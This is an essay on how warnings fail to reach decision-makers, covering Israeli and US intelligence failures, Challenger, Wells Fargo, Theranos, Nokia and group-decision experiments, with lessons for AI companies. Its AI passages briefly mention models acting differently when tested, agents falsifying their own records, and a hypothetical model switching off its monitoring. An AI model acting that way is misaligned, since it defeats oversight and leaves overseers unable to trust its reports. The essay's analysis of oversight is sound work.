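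Eli Zeira, Israel's head of military intelligence, had some grounds for his view. The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures* reports his testimony that Egypt had massed troops in 1971, 1972 and May 1973 without attacking, so an officer who saw this a fourth time took it for a drill. But an enemy can use exercises to make its preparations look routine, and a false alarm would have harmed Israel far less than a missed attack.

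Some information never reached the prime minister, Golda Meir. Zvi Zamir, who led the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, testified that officials had still been debating whether they were seeing a war or an exercise. They "didn't want to give the Prime Minister an incomplete report", he said, according to Israel National News. His motive was reasonable, but Meir most needed to know about her advisers' disagreement while it was unresolved.

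Nobody else could easily correct the mistake, because military intelligence was the only body that evaluated intelligence for the army and ministers. Zeira had also promised the army enough warning to call up its reserves, a promise the Agranat Commission called groundless. Commanders trusted him so completely that they had no detailed plan for holding off both enemies without the reserves.

The Agranat Commission recommended removing David Elazar, the chief of staff, as well as Zeira and his research chief. Elazar later said that he would have mobilised sooner with more information, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. The inquiry thought that he already had enough to recommend a partial mobilisation at the start of that week, so in its view filtering didn't explain the whole delay.

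The inquiry cleared Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, because his advisers hadn't recommended stronger precautions. Many Israelis found this unfair, and Meir announced her government's resignation nine days after the report. The ruling also set a precedent that gave ministers less reason to seek a second opinion, since they could escape blame by following their advisers. Israel did create a devil's-advocate unit inside military intelligence, whose officers argue against the prevailing view.

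### Pressure or honest error?

Scholars disagree about whether American intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq because policymakers pushed them. Paul Pillar, who oversaw intelligence on the Near East from 2000 to 2005, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that the Bush administration had used intelligence to justify a war it had already chosen. He wrote that analysts could tell which conclusions the administration would welcome, so nobody had to order them to change their work. Joshua Rovner argued in *Fixing the Facts* (2011) that leaders are most likely to pressure agencies after publicly committing to a disputed policy, because they need the agencies' authority to win the argument.

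Robert Jervis put more weight on honest error. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he argued that the agencies' belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction was plausible given Saddam Hussein's past behaviour, and that better analysis would have made them less certain without necessarily reversing their conclusion. The WMD Commission similarly found no evidence that political pressure changed any judgement.

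Much of the record supports Jervis. Curveball's reports began a year before George W. Bush took office, and analysts had already raised their estimate of the threat in 2000. Foreign intelligence services made similar mistakes. The analysts told the commission that nobody had made them change a conclusion, and some continued to defend Curveball even after the administration had gone to war. The official responsible for the Near East, which was Pillar's post, told the commission he didn't see how analysts could have reached a different conclusion about Iraq's weapons from the evidence they had.

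Other evidence supports Pillar and Rovner. The same official described a "climate" in which analysts expected war. A participant from the Energy Department said the department "did not want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The White House commissioned a public paper on Iraq's weapons in May 2002, before anyone started the secret estimate. When officials later tried to make the two documents match, they dropped cautious phrases such as "we assess" from the estimate's main conclusions.

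The analysts' denials are also weaker evidence than they seem. An analyst may not notice that expecting a war has affected her judgement, and one who does has reasons not to admit it. Much of Pillar's complaint was about how policymakers used the intelligence, which the commission had no authority to investigate.

The false belief that Iraq had these weapons was probably mostly an honest error, but the approach of war helps explain why officials expressed it with so little doubt. The Israeli case shows that intelligence can be wrong without pressure from leaders. The Agranat inquiry didn't blame Meir or Dayan for the intelligence officers' belief, and both had good reason to want an accurate warning.

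### Rules for honest analysis

In 2007 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates American intelligence agencies, issued Intelligence Community Directive 203. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) with later amendments, requires analysts to be objective and politically independent. It also tells them how to write. Among other things, they must:

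- describe how good their sources are and say what might make them unreliable
- explain why they are uncertain, and what new information would change their view
- separate evidence from assumptions
- consider other plausible explanations
- say when a judgement differs from an earlier one

Analysts must also use fixed terms for probability. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, for example, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. They can't state their confidence in the evidence and the probability of an event in the same sentence, because readers might confuse the two.

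Under these rules, the 2002 estimate should have explained that it relied mainly on one man whom American agencies couldn't question. It should also have addressed the possibility that the searches for the laboratories had failed because there were none. Such statements reduce uncertainty absorption because the reader gets some of the evidence along with the conclusion, but they have to be easy to find. The estimate did warn that the agencies knew less about Iraq's nuclear programme than they had before the 1991 Gulf War, but only on page 13, after stating twice that Iraq was rebuilding the programme.

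There is little evidence on whether the directive works. ODNI has reviewers rate reports against the standards, but van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI rating scale issues abound*, asks whether the ratings are reliable or even measure the right thing. No published study seems to compare the accuracy of American intelligence before and after 2007. Such a study would be difficult because the agencies keep many judgements secret and the questions they face change from year to year.

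A dispute in 2025 tested the rule on political independence. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, concluded that Venezuela's government probably wasn't directing a criminal gang in the United States. The Trump administration had claimed the opposite. Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty*, an opinion piece by a former CIA manager, describes emails in which the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the council to revise its assessment so opponents couldn't use it against Gabbard or the president.

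The council softened the wording but, perhaps partly because of the directive, kept its conclusion. Gabbard then dismissed the council's acting chair and his deputy, and an aide accused them of "politicizing intelligence". Other analysts may have learned that reaching such conclusions is risky.

Gabbard's office also added another layer of approval for the council's reports. One intelligence official said the extra steps had reduced the flow to "a trickle", according to Axios' *Gabbard tightens grip on intel assessments after Venezuela clash* (2025). The office replied that it was normal for the director or her deputy to review reports before publication.

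### What AI companies can learn from this

Someone at an AI company could easily make the CIA division chief's mistake. A researcher who sees six strange runs in two hundred may consider them unimportant if she doesn't know that executives are relying on that test to approve a release. With little effort, a company could tell its researchers which results a decision depends on and ask them directly whether they still trust those results.

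As with Zeira's promise, executives may approve a risky test because they expect a monitor to warn them if a model misbehaves. OpenAI learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from the victim's announcement, so a company also needs a plan in case no warning comes.

The comparison with AI companies is weaker when it comes to hidden facts. Saddam's government obstructed inspectors and the Germans refused access to Curveball, but a company owns its model and can usually rerun a test. However, some models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own records. Evaluators who suspect deception could then repeat the CIA's mistake with the wall and treat every reassuring result as proof of hiding. Evaluators who are sure that a model is safe could repeat Israel's mistake and dismiss every bad run as a fault in the test. Both groups can partly protect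 themselves by writing down beforehand which results would change their minds.

Secrecy rules also have less justification inside an AI company than in an intelligence agency. CIA officers warned that Curveball's family in Iraq would be killed if anyone identified him, so they had a serious reason to limit what they shared. AI companies mostly protect trade secrets and security details. Protecting these is a good reason to keep a model's design from competitors, but a poor reason to keep a test result from the company's own directors.

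Elected leaders can also demand answers in a way that has no real equivalent in the AI industry. Bush gave the Silberman-Robb commission access to the agencies' documents on Iraq's weapons, and its staff interviewed hundreds of current and former officials. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack depended on what OpenAI agreed to show them. Congress can compel testimony from a company, but the House Democrats who wrote to Altman could only ask him to reply.

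## How have companies and engineering projects kept warnings from those in charge?

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, questioned people at every level and found that the officials who approved the launch had never heard that engineers opposed it. Leaders at the bank Wells Fargo, the blood-testing company Theranos and the phone maker Nokia also lacked information that people below them had, but for different reasons.

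### The night before Challenger's launch

Rubber seals called O-rings stopped hot gas from leaking through the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, answered to managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, and Jesse Moore, NASA's head of space flight, ranked above those managers.

On the evening of 27 January, with freezing weather on the way, Thiokol's engineers told Marshall by teleconference that cold seals might close too slowly. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F (12°C), the coldest on any earlier flight. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said that he was "appalled" but that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Larry Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol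 was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch.

Thiokol's staff left the call for half an hour to talk among themselves. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. According to Boisjoly, a senior vice president then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers decided to recommend launching. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that night its managers tried to prove that the boosters would fail and couldn't.

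Thiokol's managers had therefore heard the warning and overruled it. The filtering came when people described the dispute to others:

| When | Who told whom | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| From 8.45 p.m. | Thiokol's engineers to Marshall's managers | Don't launch below 53°F |
| About 11 p.m. | Thiokol's managers to Marshall's managers | The cold is a concern, but the data are inconclusive and we recommend launching |
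| About 11.30 p.m. | Mulloy to Aldrich | Rough seas may delay recovery of the boosters (nothing about the seals) |
| About 5 a.m. | Mulloy and his boss, Stanley Reinartz, to Marshall's director, William Lucas | Thiokol had a concern about the cold, and it has been resolved |

Reinartz told the commission that he himself had decided not to inform Aldrich, although a colleague had suggested telling him. Mulloy said managers at his level had settled the matter, and that many such problems never reached Aldrich or Moore. Lucas, who wasn't in the chain that approved launches, told nobody in it. Moore, Aldrich and the launch director, Gene Thomas, all said they hadn't known of Thiokol's objection.

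Early on the afternoon of 27 January, NASA's managers polled everyone for reasons not to launch, and at 2 p.m. they told people to call if a problem came up. Thiokol's engineers met at about 2.30 to discuss the cold, but by midnight Marshall's managers no longer thought there was a problem to report. Asking people to report any problem lets each manager decide what counts as one. Aldrich would probably have learned more by asking whether anyone had advised against launching, even if they had since withdrawn the advice.

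### Broken rules or ordinary ones?

The Rogers Commission blamed poor communication and a management structure that let safety problems bypass key people. It thought that Marshall's managers tended to contain serious problems instead of passing them on, and that Thiokol had changed its position to please a major customer.

The seal problem was also much older than the cold forecast. In July 1985, after hot gas had damaged a backup seal, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. Moore and Aldrich didn't know about the constraint or the waivers. Mulloy testified that everyone knew about the damage from NASA's readiness reviews, but the commission found no mention of it in several inches of paperwork for Challenger's last flight. Aldrich later found that the booster managers had stopped classing seal erosion as an anomaly, so the reports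 his office received no longer included it.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first believed that NASA's managers had broken safety rules to keep to their schedule. She changed her mind after reading the original documents in the National Archives, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She told Times Higher Education, in *Risk in the rules*, that the supposed violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules". Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) explains the disaster by the "normalisation of deviance", in which people gradually come to accept departures from what they once considered safe. The seals weren't supposed to erode at all. When they did, engineers studied the damage and tried a fix, and the shuttle returned safely, so a little erosion began to seem acceptable.

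After gas eroded a seal on an earlier shuttle flight to a third of the depth at which seals failed in tests, officials concluded that they had a "safety factor of three". In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that a bridge has no safety factor if a beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, because the beam wasn't meant to crack.

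Boisjoly's testimony partly supports Vaughan, since he had been comfortable with flying in ordinary weather despite the erosion. But he hadn't simply got used to the erosion. The previous summer he had warned Thiokol's management, in a memo reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, that without urgent work on the joint "we stand in jeopardy of losing a flight". Aldrich also pointed out that NASA's rules required managers to report critical problems to him. Marshall's managers followed that rule only if they believed the seals weren't critical. They probably believed this, because the shuttle had returned safely every time.

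The two explanations call for different remedies. If a few managers suppressed a warning, NASA could replace them, but if the organisation had redefined what counted as a warning, their successors would probably make the same mistake. In 2003 NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after foam from the fuel tank damaged its wing. Investigators reported similar failings, which is decent evidence for Vaughan's explanation.

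### One in 100, or one in 100,000?

Feynman also asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in disaster. Working engineers said about 1 in 100, while management said 1 in 100,000. He noted that at management's rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The engineers didn't all agree either. For a failure of the main engines, he collected these estimates:

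| Source | Estimated chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| NASA engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at the engines' manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The manufacturer's engineers were much more optimistic than the outsider, so technical knowledge didn't guarantee a cautious estimate.

Feynman suggested that NASA may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to secure government money, or that its managers may have sincerely believed their low estimate of the risk because of "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers. Only the second explanation would involve filtering. Either way, managers could have learned of the disagreement as Feynman did, by asking engineers for a number. NASA preferred "engineering judgment" to numerical probabilities for crewed flights, which made the large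 gap between the managers' and engineers' estimates easy to miss. The shuttle programme eventually lost two crews in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

### A true number that misled Wells Fargo's board

Branch employees at Wells Fargo, an American bank, faced heavy pressure to meet sales targets, and some opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The bank's independent directors commissioned an inquiry, for which a law firm conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) describes how executives kept the scale of the problem from the board.

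On 19 May 2015 executives told the board's Risk Committee that the bank had dismissed 230 employees. That figure covered only one investigation, into people who had made at least 50 suspicious changes to customers' phone numbers in three months. The bank's Internal Investigations group had counted 2,522 dismissals and resignations over sales abuses, with 1,229 in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014.

The committee had requested the overall figure, and John Stumpf, the chief executive, had told staff to include the number of dismissals. A draft said that about 1% of employees in the regional bank had lost their jobs this way. Staff deleted the 1% figure during a conference call. Everyone on the call who spoke to the investigators said they couldn't remember why. The investigators concluded from emails that the retail division's risk officer had probably called the figure unreliable, with support from Carrie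 Tolstedt, the head of the division. The head of Internal Investigations had defended the figure.

Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, on legal advice. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination. The case concerned the dismissal figures left out of a memo for that same committee meeting.

The directors learned the numbers in stages:

| Date | What directors received |
|---|---|
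| Before 2014 | Mentions of sales abuses in long quarterly reports, grouped with embezzlement and other misconduct |
| May 2015 | 230 dismissals |
| May 2016 | 1,327 dismissals and resignations in 2014, and 960 in 2015 |
| September 2016 | About 5,300 dismissals between January 2011 and March 2016 |

The board learned of the full 5,300 only when the bank settled with regulators and the Los Angeles city attorney, as the report stresses, but the audit committee had received figures adding up to 2,287 four months earlier. Its members could have asked then about the years before 2014.

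Asking once wasn't enough in this case. The Risk Committee was furious about the May 2015 presentation, yet in February 2016 directors still thought the bank had dismissed about 230 people, mostly in southern California. The head of Internal Investigations had much better figures, and a director who asked that person directly could presumably have got them within a day.

The directors were also judging themselves, since the four who oversaw the inquiry included Enrique Hernandez, who chaired the Risk Committee, according to a California State Assembly background paper. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argued that the report failed to find the scandal's root causes, and Canadian HR Reporter titled its article *Wells Fargo board's report is too kind to itself*. A firm that advises shareholders recommended voting against 12 of the bank's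 15 directors, according to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*. In the report, the directors do admit that the board should have demanded more detail and pushed harder for Tolstedt's removal. The report is more convincing on the deleted figure, where it relies on emails, than on how much blame the directors deserve.

### The questions Theranos's directors didn't ask

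Wells Fargo's directors asked the right question but got a misleading answer, while most of Theranos's directors understood too little about blood tests to know what to ask.

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and claimed its machines could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood. John Carreyrou, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who exposed the company, describes in *Bad Blood* (2018) how she assembled its board. George Shultz, a former US secretary of state, joined in 2011 and introduced her to friends from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. Henry Kissinger, two former senators, a former defence secretary and two retired military commanders became directors. One of the senators had been a heart surgeon, and an epidemiologist joined later, but the board had no specialist in laboratory testing.

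Avie Tevanian, an earlier Theranos director and former head of software at Apple, asked in 2007 to see the contracts behind Theranos's revenue forecasts. The chairman told him that Holmes wanted him to resign, and he left. Holmes later gained more than 99% of the shareholders' votes, so her directors had little power even if they disagreed with her.

The most useful question would have been which machine ran each test. American financial regulators said in 2018 that Theranos had used its own analyser for only about 12 tests and had run the others on machines made by other companies, some of them modified. Holmes and the laboratory staff knew this. James Mattis, one of the retired commanders, testified at Holmes's trial in 2021 that he hadn't known how much the company relied on other firms' machines. While still in the military, he had supported a study to compare Theranos's results with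 ordinary blood tests. Although Carreyrou writes that the study hadn't begun when Mattis retired in 2013, Mattis joined the board that year.

One Theranos director, George Shultz, did hear a detailed warning. In 2014 his grandson Tyler, who had worked at the company, told him that its tests were unreliable. No manager had softened the message, but Shultz couldn't judge the technical dispute himself, so he believed the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, whom he trusted more. He could have asked an independent laboratory to test the same blood samples. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

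### Fear at Nokia

In 2007, the year Apple launched the iPhone, Nokia sold about half of the world's smartphones. By 2010 its share had fallen to about a third. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) examines why, using 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts. The interviews took place between November 2012 and February 2014 and averaged about 80 minutes. The researchers promised interviewees anonymity and checked their accounts against internal documents and nearly 1,000 articles and books.

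Nokia's top managers had good information about the iPhone roughly a year before it came out, and the chief executive raised touch screens in every executive meeting. But they didn't understand how poorly placed Nokia's own software was to compete. Many middle managers knew about serious problems but hid bad results from user tests, put on demonstrations that faked progress, or waited for someone else to speak first.

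Managers at Nokia were afraid of their superiors. Interviewees described a chairman who shouted at people in front of their colleagues, and another executive who once hit a table so hard that pieces of fruit flew off it. A senior manager said that anyone who refused an unreasonable deadline would "be labeled as a loser". Another recalled a colleague who wouldn't criticise a decision because he had a family and small children. The few managers who had already earned enough money and reputation, at Nokia or elsewhere, were less afraid. Others saw no point in speaking up. One recalled thinking, "Why tell top managers about this? It won't make things any better," according to the business website Paul Writer.

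Top managers also didn't tell middle managers how worried they were. They feared competitors and investors, and one said he couldn't publicly admit that Symbian, Nokia's main operating system, was no good, because sales would suffer. He also thought staff had to keep believing in it. Middle managers therefore heard reassurances about the competition from people who were privately alarmed by it, which gave them less reason to risk their careers over a software problem.

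The top managers constantly asked about progress, but they encouraged optimistic answers by setting tough deadlines and favouring people who promised more, much as in Prendergast's model of yes-men. None of them was a software engineer, so they found the answers hard to check. They might have learned more by trying unfinished phones themselves, or by asking engineers what would go wrong before asking when the product would be ready.

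Vuori and Huy tested their explanation on people who had been there. Of the 23 interviewees who saw it, 21 agreed. The researchers also sent a summary to 331 former managers and invited disagreement. Only 37 replied, and 34 of them supported the main findings. The people who replied may have felt more strongly than the rest. Fear also can't explain everything, since many middle managers thought the iPhone was a bad phone because it lacked fast 3G data. They didn't see their own company's weakness, so they couldn't warn anyone about it.

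Nokia's board later tried to change how it talked to executives. Vuori and Huy studied the company's move from phones to network equipment in *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions During Strategy Making* (2022). According to *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* (2018), which describes the research and its 120 interviews, directors enforced new norms for conversation, generated many options instead of one plan, and encouraged managers to look at data that contradicted their instincts. The researchers credit these changes with increasing trust, but a study of one company can't show whether they would work elsewhere.

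### Counting the warnings that were wrong

Investigators studied all four organisations because something had gone badly wrong. Investigators who look for warnings after a disaster usually find some, but few people search the files of a project that went well. Hardy testified that the argument on the night before Challenger's launch was much like many earlier ones about readiness to fly. The commission's account of that night doesn't record how many of those earlier arguments ended with managers setting aside a concern and the shuttle returning safely.

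The Nokia case has the same problem. The chairman whose temper frightened many people had been chief executive from 1992 to 2006, while Nokia came to dominate its industry. Fear may have done serious damage once the company had to build a new kind of software, but it evidently didn't prevent the company's earlier success. To measure the effect of fear, researchers would also need to study successful companies whose staff were afraid and failed companies whose staff were not.

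Suppose a contractor's engineers object to 20 launches, managers overrule them every time, and one flight ends in disaster. An inquiry would correctly find that the managers rejected a valid warning, and the managers could correctly reply that the other 19 were false alarms. They should still have listened if delaying a launch does less than a twentieth as much harm as losing a shuttle and its crew. Warnings that are usually wrong can still be worth acting on, so judging the managers' decisions requires comparing these harms as well as counting false alarms.

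Knowing the outcome also affects how people judge a decision. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about obscure historical events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who were told the outcome rated it as more likely than those who weren't, even when he asked them to answer as if they hadn't known it. Thomas told the Rogers Commission that he wouldn't have launched Challenger if he had known about the 53°F limit. He may be right, but he said this after learning that the seals had failed.

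Thiokol's case looked weaker that night than it does now. Hot gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly admitted that he couldn't quantify the effect of cold. But NASA's records already contained better evidence, and anyone in the telephone conference could have asked for a comparison of all the earlier flights, including those without damage. When the commission later made that comparison, it found seal problems on all four of the coldest flights but on only three of the other 20.

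Documents written before the outcome are the best protection against hindsight bias. Thiokol recommended a minimum launch temperature of 53°F in charts made before the Challenger launch, and personal notes from 2005 to 2007 already described fear at Nokia. An organisation could measure how often its own warnings were right by logging each one as it came in, along with the decision and the reason for it, and checking them all a year later, including those that people had forgotten.

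## Do groups of advisers share what they know, and does appointed dissent help?

Nobody in the telephone conference before Challenger's launch compared all the earlier flights, although the participants could have assembled the records between them. Psychologists study failures like this with a task called a hidden profile, in which each member of a group is given some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. The shared facts point to the wrong answer, so the group can find the right one only if members tell each other the rest.

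### Three advisers and a release

Suppose a chief executive asks three advisers whether to release a model, and ten equally important facts bear on the answer. Four favour release, and all three advisers know them from the same briefing. Six favour delay, and each adviser knows two of those from her own work:

| Adviser | Reasons to release (the same four for everyone) | Reasons to delay that only she knows |
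|---|---|---|
| Head of testing | 4 | The model switched off its monitoring in six runs, and the repeat test isn't finished |
| Head of security | 4 | A contractor can still reach the model's servers, and the fix will take two weeks |
| Head of user safety | 4 | The model gave teenagers dangerous medical advice, and the age checks often fail |
| All three together | 4 | 6 |

Each adviser sees four reasons to release and two to delay, so each would honestly recommend release. If the chief executive asks only for recommendations, all three will advise him to do the wrong thing. Unlike the eight advisers who had all read one report, these three have plenty of independent evidence, but he doesn't hear it.

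A meeting may not fix this, because a fact that three people know is more likely to come up than a fact that only one knows. Suppose each adviser has an even chance of mentioning each fact she knows. A shared fact comes up unless all three leave it out, so it has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³), while an unshared fact has a 50% chance. On average, the chief executive hears 3.5 reasons to release and 3 to delay.

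People also tend to mention facts that support what they already think. If each adviser mentions a fact with probability 0.6 when it favours release and 0.3 when it favours delay, the chief executive hears an average of about 3.7 reasons to release and 1.8 to delay, even though nobody is afraid of him or wants to mislead him.

### What groups do in experiments

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) had groups of four students choose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while the other two had four of each. In some groups, every member read everything. In the rest, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, though the group still had all eight between them.

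Candidate A won in 83% of the 18 fully informed groups but in only 18% of the 38 groups whose information was divided among members. In one version of the experiment, discussion made matters worse, raising the share of students who preferred Candidate B from 61% to 75%. The researchers had warned the students that other members might have information they lacked. The seven groups with divided information that chose A each happened to include at least two people who had preferred him from the start.

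Later experiments have mostly had similar results. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012 and found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best answer than fully informed groups. According to *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021), they also found that the quality of the decision had a correlation of 0.56 with how fully members pooled their unshared facts, but only 0.25 with how much they focused their discussion on those facts. These are only correlations, but they suggest a chair should first make sure every fact comes out, and worry less about how long the group spends on each.

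Groups can fail this way even when their members have the same aims. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment in which everyone had the same preferences and earned money for good decisions, but most groups still chose the inferior option.

Hearing the facts may not be enough either. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people misleading information first and then a written discussion containing every fact. The participants still hardly ever found the right answer, apparently because they judged new facts by how well those facts fitted their first opinion. Nicholson and colleagues cite a later, lower estimate that almost half of groups would fail for this reason even if they shared everything.

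Researchers design these tasks so that the shared facts mislead, and nobody knows how often that happens in a company. Groups can still choose the right candidate for a university post, as 23 of the 44 analysed did in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024). The researchers had told the groups of strangers that exactly one candidate was the most suitable and that every attribute counted equally. The successful groups hadn't talked for noticeably longer than the others, so a longer meeting alone may not help.

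A chief executive can't avoid the problem by asking several AI agents to discuss a release. Li, Naito and Shirado built 65 hidden-profile tasks for groups of agents in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025). According to the summary in *Consilience* (2026), agents running 15 different models persistently failed to combine what they knew, and larger models or better reasoners weren't reliably better at it. Newer models may do better, but a company should test that before relying on them.

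### Groupthink

In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis argued that close-knit groups can make bad decisions because their members want agreement so much that they stop examining the alternatives realistically. He thought this was most likely when the group was isolated and under stress, and when its leader pushed his own preference.

Janis's best-known example is the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba that President Kennedy approved in 1961. Arthur Schlesinger, one of Kennedy's advisers, opposed the plan in private memos but said little in the meetings. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took him aside and told him not to push his doubts further because the president had made up his mind. Janis called people who protect a leader from unwelcome opinions "mindguards". They often act without instruction from the leader.

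Tests of the theory have had mixed results. In a 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers, teams whose leaders encouraged discussion proposed more solutions and used more facts, but close-knit teams did no worse than others. In 1992 Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared historians' accounts of the decisions Janis had studied, and mostly agreed with him about which groups had suffered from groupthink. But they linked it to faulty procedures and leadership, and found little sign that closeness or stress mattered. In 1998 Roderick Kramer used records that Janis hadn't seen to argue that Kennedy's political calculations explained the Bay of Pigs decision better than any wish for harmony.

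Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) point out in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* that groupthink research has relied mostly on ratings made after the fact, which hindsight can distort.

The best-supported part of Janis's theory concerns the leader's behaviour and the group's procedures. This gives a chief executive another reason to withhold his opinion at first, but little reason to break up a team because its members get on well. The hidden-profile experiments also show that groups can ignore important facts without groupthink, since strangers with no loyalty to one another do it too.

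### Sincere dissenters and appointed ones

One of Janis's remedies was to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the group's preferred plan, whether or not she agrees with it. She is meant to have the same effect as someone who really disagrees.

Real disagreement does seem to help. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had groups of three choose between four job candidates, with the evidence for the best one divided among the members:

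| Opinions before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Everyone preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, but nobody preferred the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Dissenters helped even when they were wrong, because the others had to explain themselves. Groups that disagreed talked for about 70% longer than groups that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the available information rather than 54%. One of the groups that agreed chose without mentioning any facts about the candidates. The difference between 7% and 26% rests on few groups and is barely statistically significant. The benefit of having someone who prefers the right answer is much larger and better established.

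The same benefit is harder to get from an appointed dissenter. In an experiment by Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues, described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), each participant discussed a compensation case with what seemed to be three other people, whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Two agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low, and in some versions the third argued for a high amount. He appeared either to be giving his true opinion or to be playing devil's advocate at the experimenter's request, but his arguments were the same word for word. Participants who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of further reasons for their original opinion.

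*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) measured the quantity and quality of the solutions people came up with when they faced a sincere dissenter or one of three devil's advocates: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one who privately disagreed with the case he was making, and one who agreed with it. The sincere dissenter did better than all three. Even an advocate who believed his own argument had less effect when people knew he had been asked to make it, perhaps because they no longer felt they needed to find out why he disagreed.

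Other experiments found more benefit from devil's advocates. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people made better decisions when they read a critique of an expert's plan than when they read only the plan. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* reports that earlier research found a benefit from both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, in which the group compares the plan with a rival one built on opposite assumptions. These findings can be reconciled with Nemeth's, because Schwenk compared an appointed dissenter with no dissenter, while Nemeth compared an appointed dissenter with a sincere one. An appointed dissenter may well be better than none but less useful than a sincere one.

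Nicholson and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Waddell, Roberto and Yoon in which groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions but reported more personal friction. Such friction may lead a group to carry out a good decision badly.

A company that wants a dissenter should therefore look first for someone who already doubts the plan. Such a person also has more reason to search for evidence, as in Che and Kartik's model of advisers who disagree with the leader.

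### Facts before opinions

Some simpler methods have worked as well as appointed dissent, or better. Nicholson and colleagues describe experiments by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which 61% of people solved a hidden profile when they didn't know what the others preferred, compared with 28% of those who did. In face-to-face groups, 40% found the answer when they exchanged facts before preferences, and 7% when they exchanged preferences first.

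It also helps to tell members who knows what, or to make them rank all the options instead of naming a favourite. Making a group accountable to an outside audience didn't improve its decisions, which suggests that oversight alone may not get executives to pool what they know. Nicholson and colleagues also tested a method of their own, in which a group imagines that its decision has gone badly wrong and explains why. Groups that did this shared more information and made better hiring decisions.

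The chief executive with three advisers could apply these findings with very little effort. Before the meeting, he could ask each adviser to write down the facts that the other two probably don't know. He could then have everyone, including himself, hold back their recommendations until the group has discussed those facts.

### The CIA's red teams

A red team is a group assigned to attack a plan, system or conclusion to find its weaknesses. Just after the attacks of 11 September 2001, George Tenet set up a red team at the CIA, called the Red Cell, to write speculative papers that challenged the agency's usual thinking. WikiLeaks published two of them in 2010, including one about what might happen if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism.

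Outsiders know little about whether the Red Cell has changed any decisions. Most of its papers are secret, and praise for it comes largely from people who worked there or read them. A paper can also be useful without changing a decision, for example by showing an official which assumption to check, but nobody would record that as a success.

An organization that has a red team may not use it when it's needed. The Red Cell was a year old when the American intelligence agencies wrote their mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the agencies had been so sure of their conclusion that they hadn't used red teams, devil's advocates or similar methods to challenge it. People who are that sure are unlikely to ask for a second opinion, so a company should decide in advance which decisions require a red team.

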